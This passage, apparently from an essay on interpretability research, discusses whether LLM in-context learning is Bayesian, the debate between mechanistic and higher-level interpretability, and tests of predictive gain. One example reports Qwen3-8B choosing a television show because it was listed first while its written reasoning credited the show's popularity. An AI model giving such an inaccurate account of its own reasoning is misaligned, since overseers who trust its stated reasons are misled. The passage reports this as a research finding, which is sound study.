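| 80 descriptions of patients, then 40 generated | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models for which they report this test, both deviated |

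Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than the others, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues put more weight on short sequences because they anticipated this problem. Their data were also artificial, and the models they tested are now old.

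In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian, but measure how much worse their predictions are than a Bayesian's. They mixed a small uniform probability into the predictions of two Qwen models. After 256 examples, each with two possible outcomes, the adjusted predictions were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse.

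These figures alone are weak evidence of how the models learn, because after 256 coin tosses, somebody who used the share of heads so far would predict almost the same thing as a Bayesian. Short sequences are more informative because a method that uses only observed frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet, whereas the models, like a Bayesian, give it some probability. "Close to Bayesian" is a weaker claim than the original, but it can still be proved wrong if its defenders state in advance how close the predictions must be.

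Other researchers have found violations of the martingale property that fade. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This is almost the reverse of the coin-toss result, where short sequences did better than long ones. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. *Position* (2025) reports a similar early shift in networks designed to make Bayesian predictions.

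*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian assumption and tries to filter out generated data that violate it. That may be a good way to build a method, but data selected this way can't count as evidence for the assumption. The martingale property can also be useful without the Bayesian assumption. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to measure whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will move as the model reasons, which shouldn't happen if only new evidence changes the belief.

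### High-level descriptions or mechanisms

Falck and colleagues tested a claim about in-context learning without examining any attention heads. Some researchers think most work on understanding models should be done at this higher level.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. They doubt that a paragraph could capture the behaviour of a large model, whose weights can take up terabytes. If it could, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller. They also argue that a short explanation will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

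Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite practical disappointments. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.

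Their argument about compression also counts against high-level descriptions, since these are short and leave out rare cases too. A mechanistic explanation doesn't have to summarise a whole model to be useful. The two approaches may not be very different either. In a comment on the article, a reader who had studied a small Llama model reported that most individual features had little effect on its predictions, but groups of features that were active together had a much larger effect. The report is brief, but it suggests that researchers can use mechanistic tools to find larger units.

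*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who had spent six months on mechanistic methods, makes a similar case for higher-level work. "Prosaic" interpretability builds general ideas from experiments on what models do, without relying on a theory of their internals. One of the essay's examples is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B can't then say that B is A. McCoy and colleagues' successful predictions about ciphers were also of this kind, since they came from facts about training and didn't refer to any component of the model.

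One commenter on the essay went further, arguing that people fundamentally care only about which outputs follow from which inputs, so researchers can skip the internals if they can describe that relationship in general terms. But the same commenter cited mechanistic interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's argument that the reversal curse is obvious to anyone who understands the mechanisms involved. If Nanda is right, a mechanism can explain why a high-level pattern holds, although the explanation would count for more if somebody had used it to predict the pattern beforehand. Another commenter considered mechanistic work the most principled approach but doubted that it would scale to the largest models in time.

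Predictive gain is neutral between levels of explanation, but the choice of test cases can favour one. A description of behaviour can do as well as a mechanism if every case is an edit to a prompt, as in CHIVE, but it usually doesn't help predict the effects of changes to activations. For example, "The model breaks lines at the right width" doesn't help anyone predict what will happen when a researcher alters the six dimensions that represent the character count.

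Good predictions about behaviour can also come from a false account of its cause. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, with *Phineas and Ferb* at the top. It chose that show in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. A predictor who believed this would have been right about every edit that left the show at the top. But when the show was moved to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

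In that case, another edit to the prompt exposed the mistake. But no prompt edit could expose a mistake about the order in which a network adds three numbers, because the order doesn't affect the answer. A test that credits only the true explanation has to include changes inside the network, such as swapping activations.
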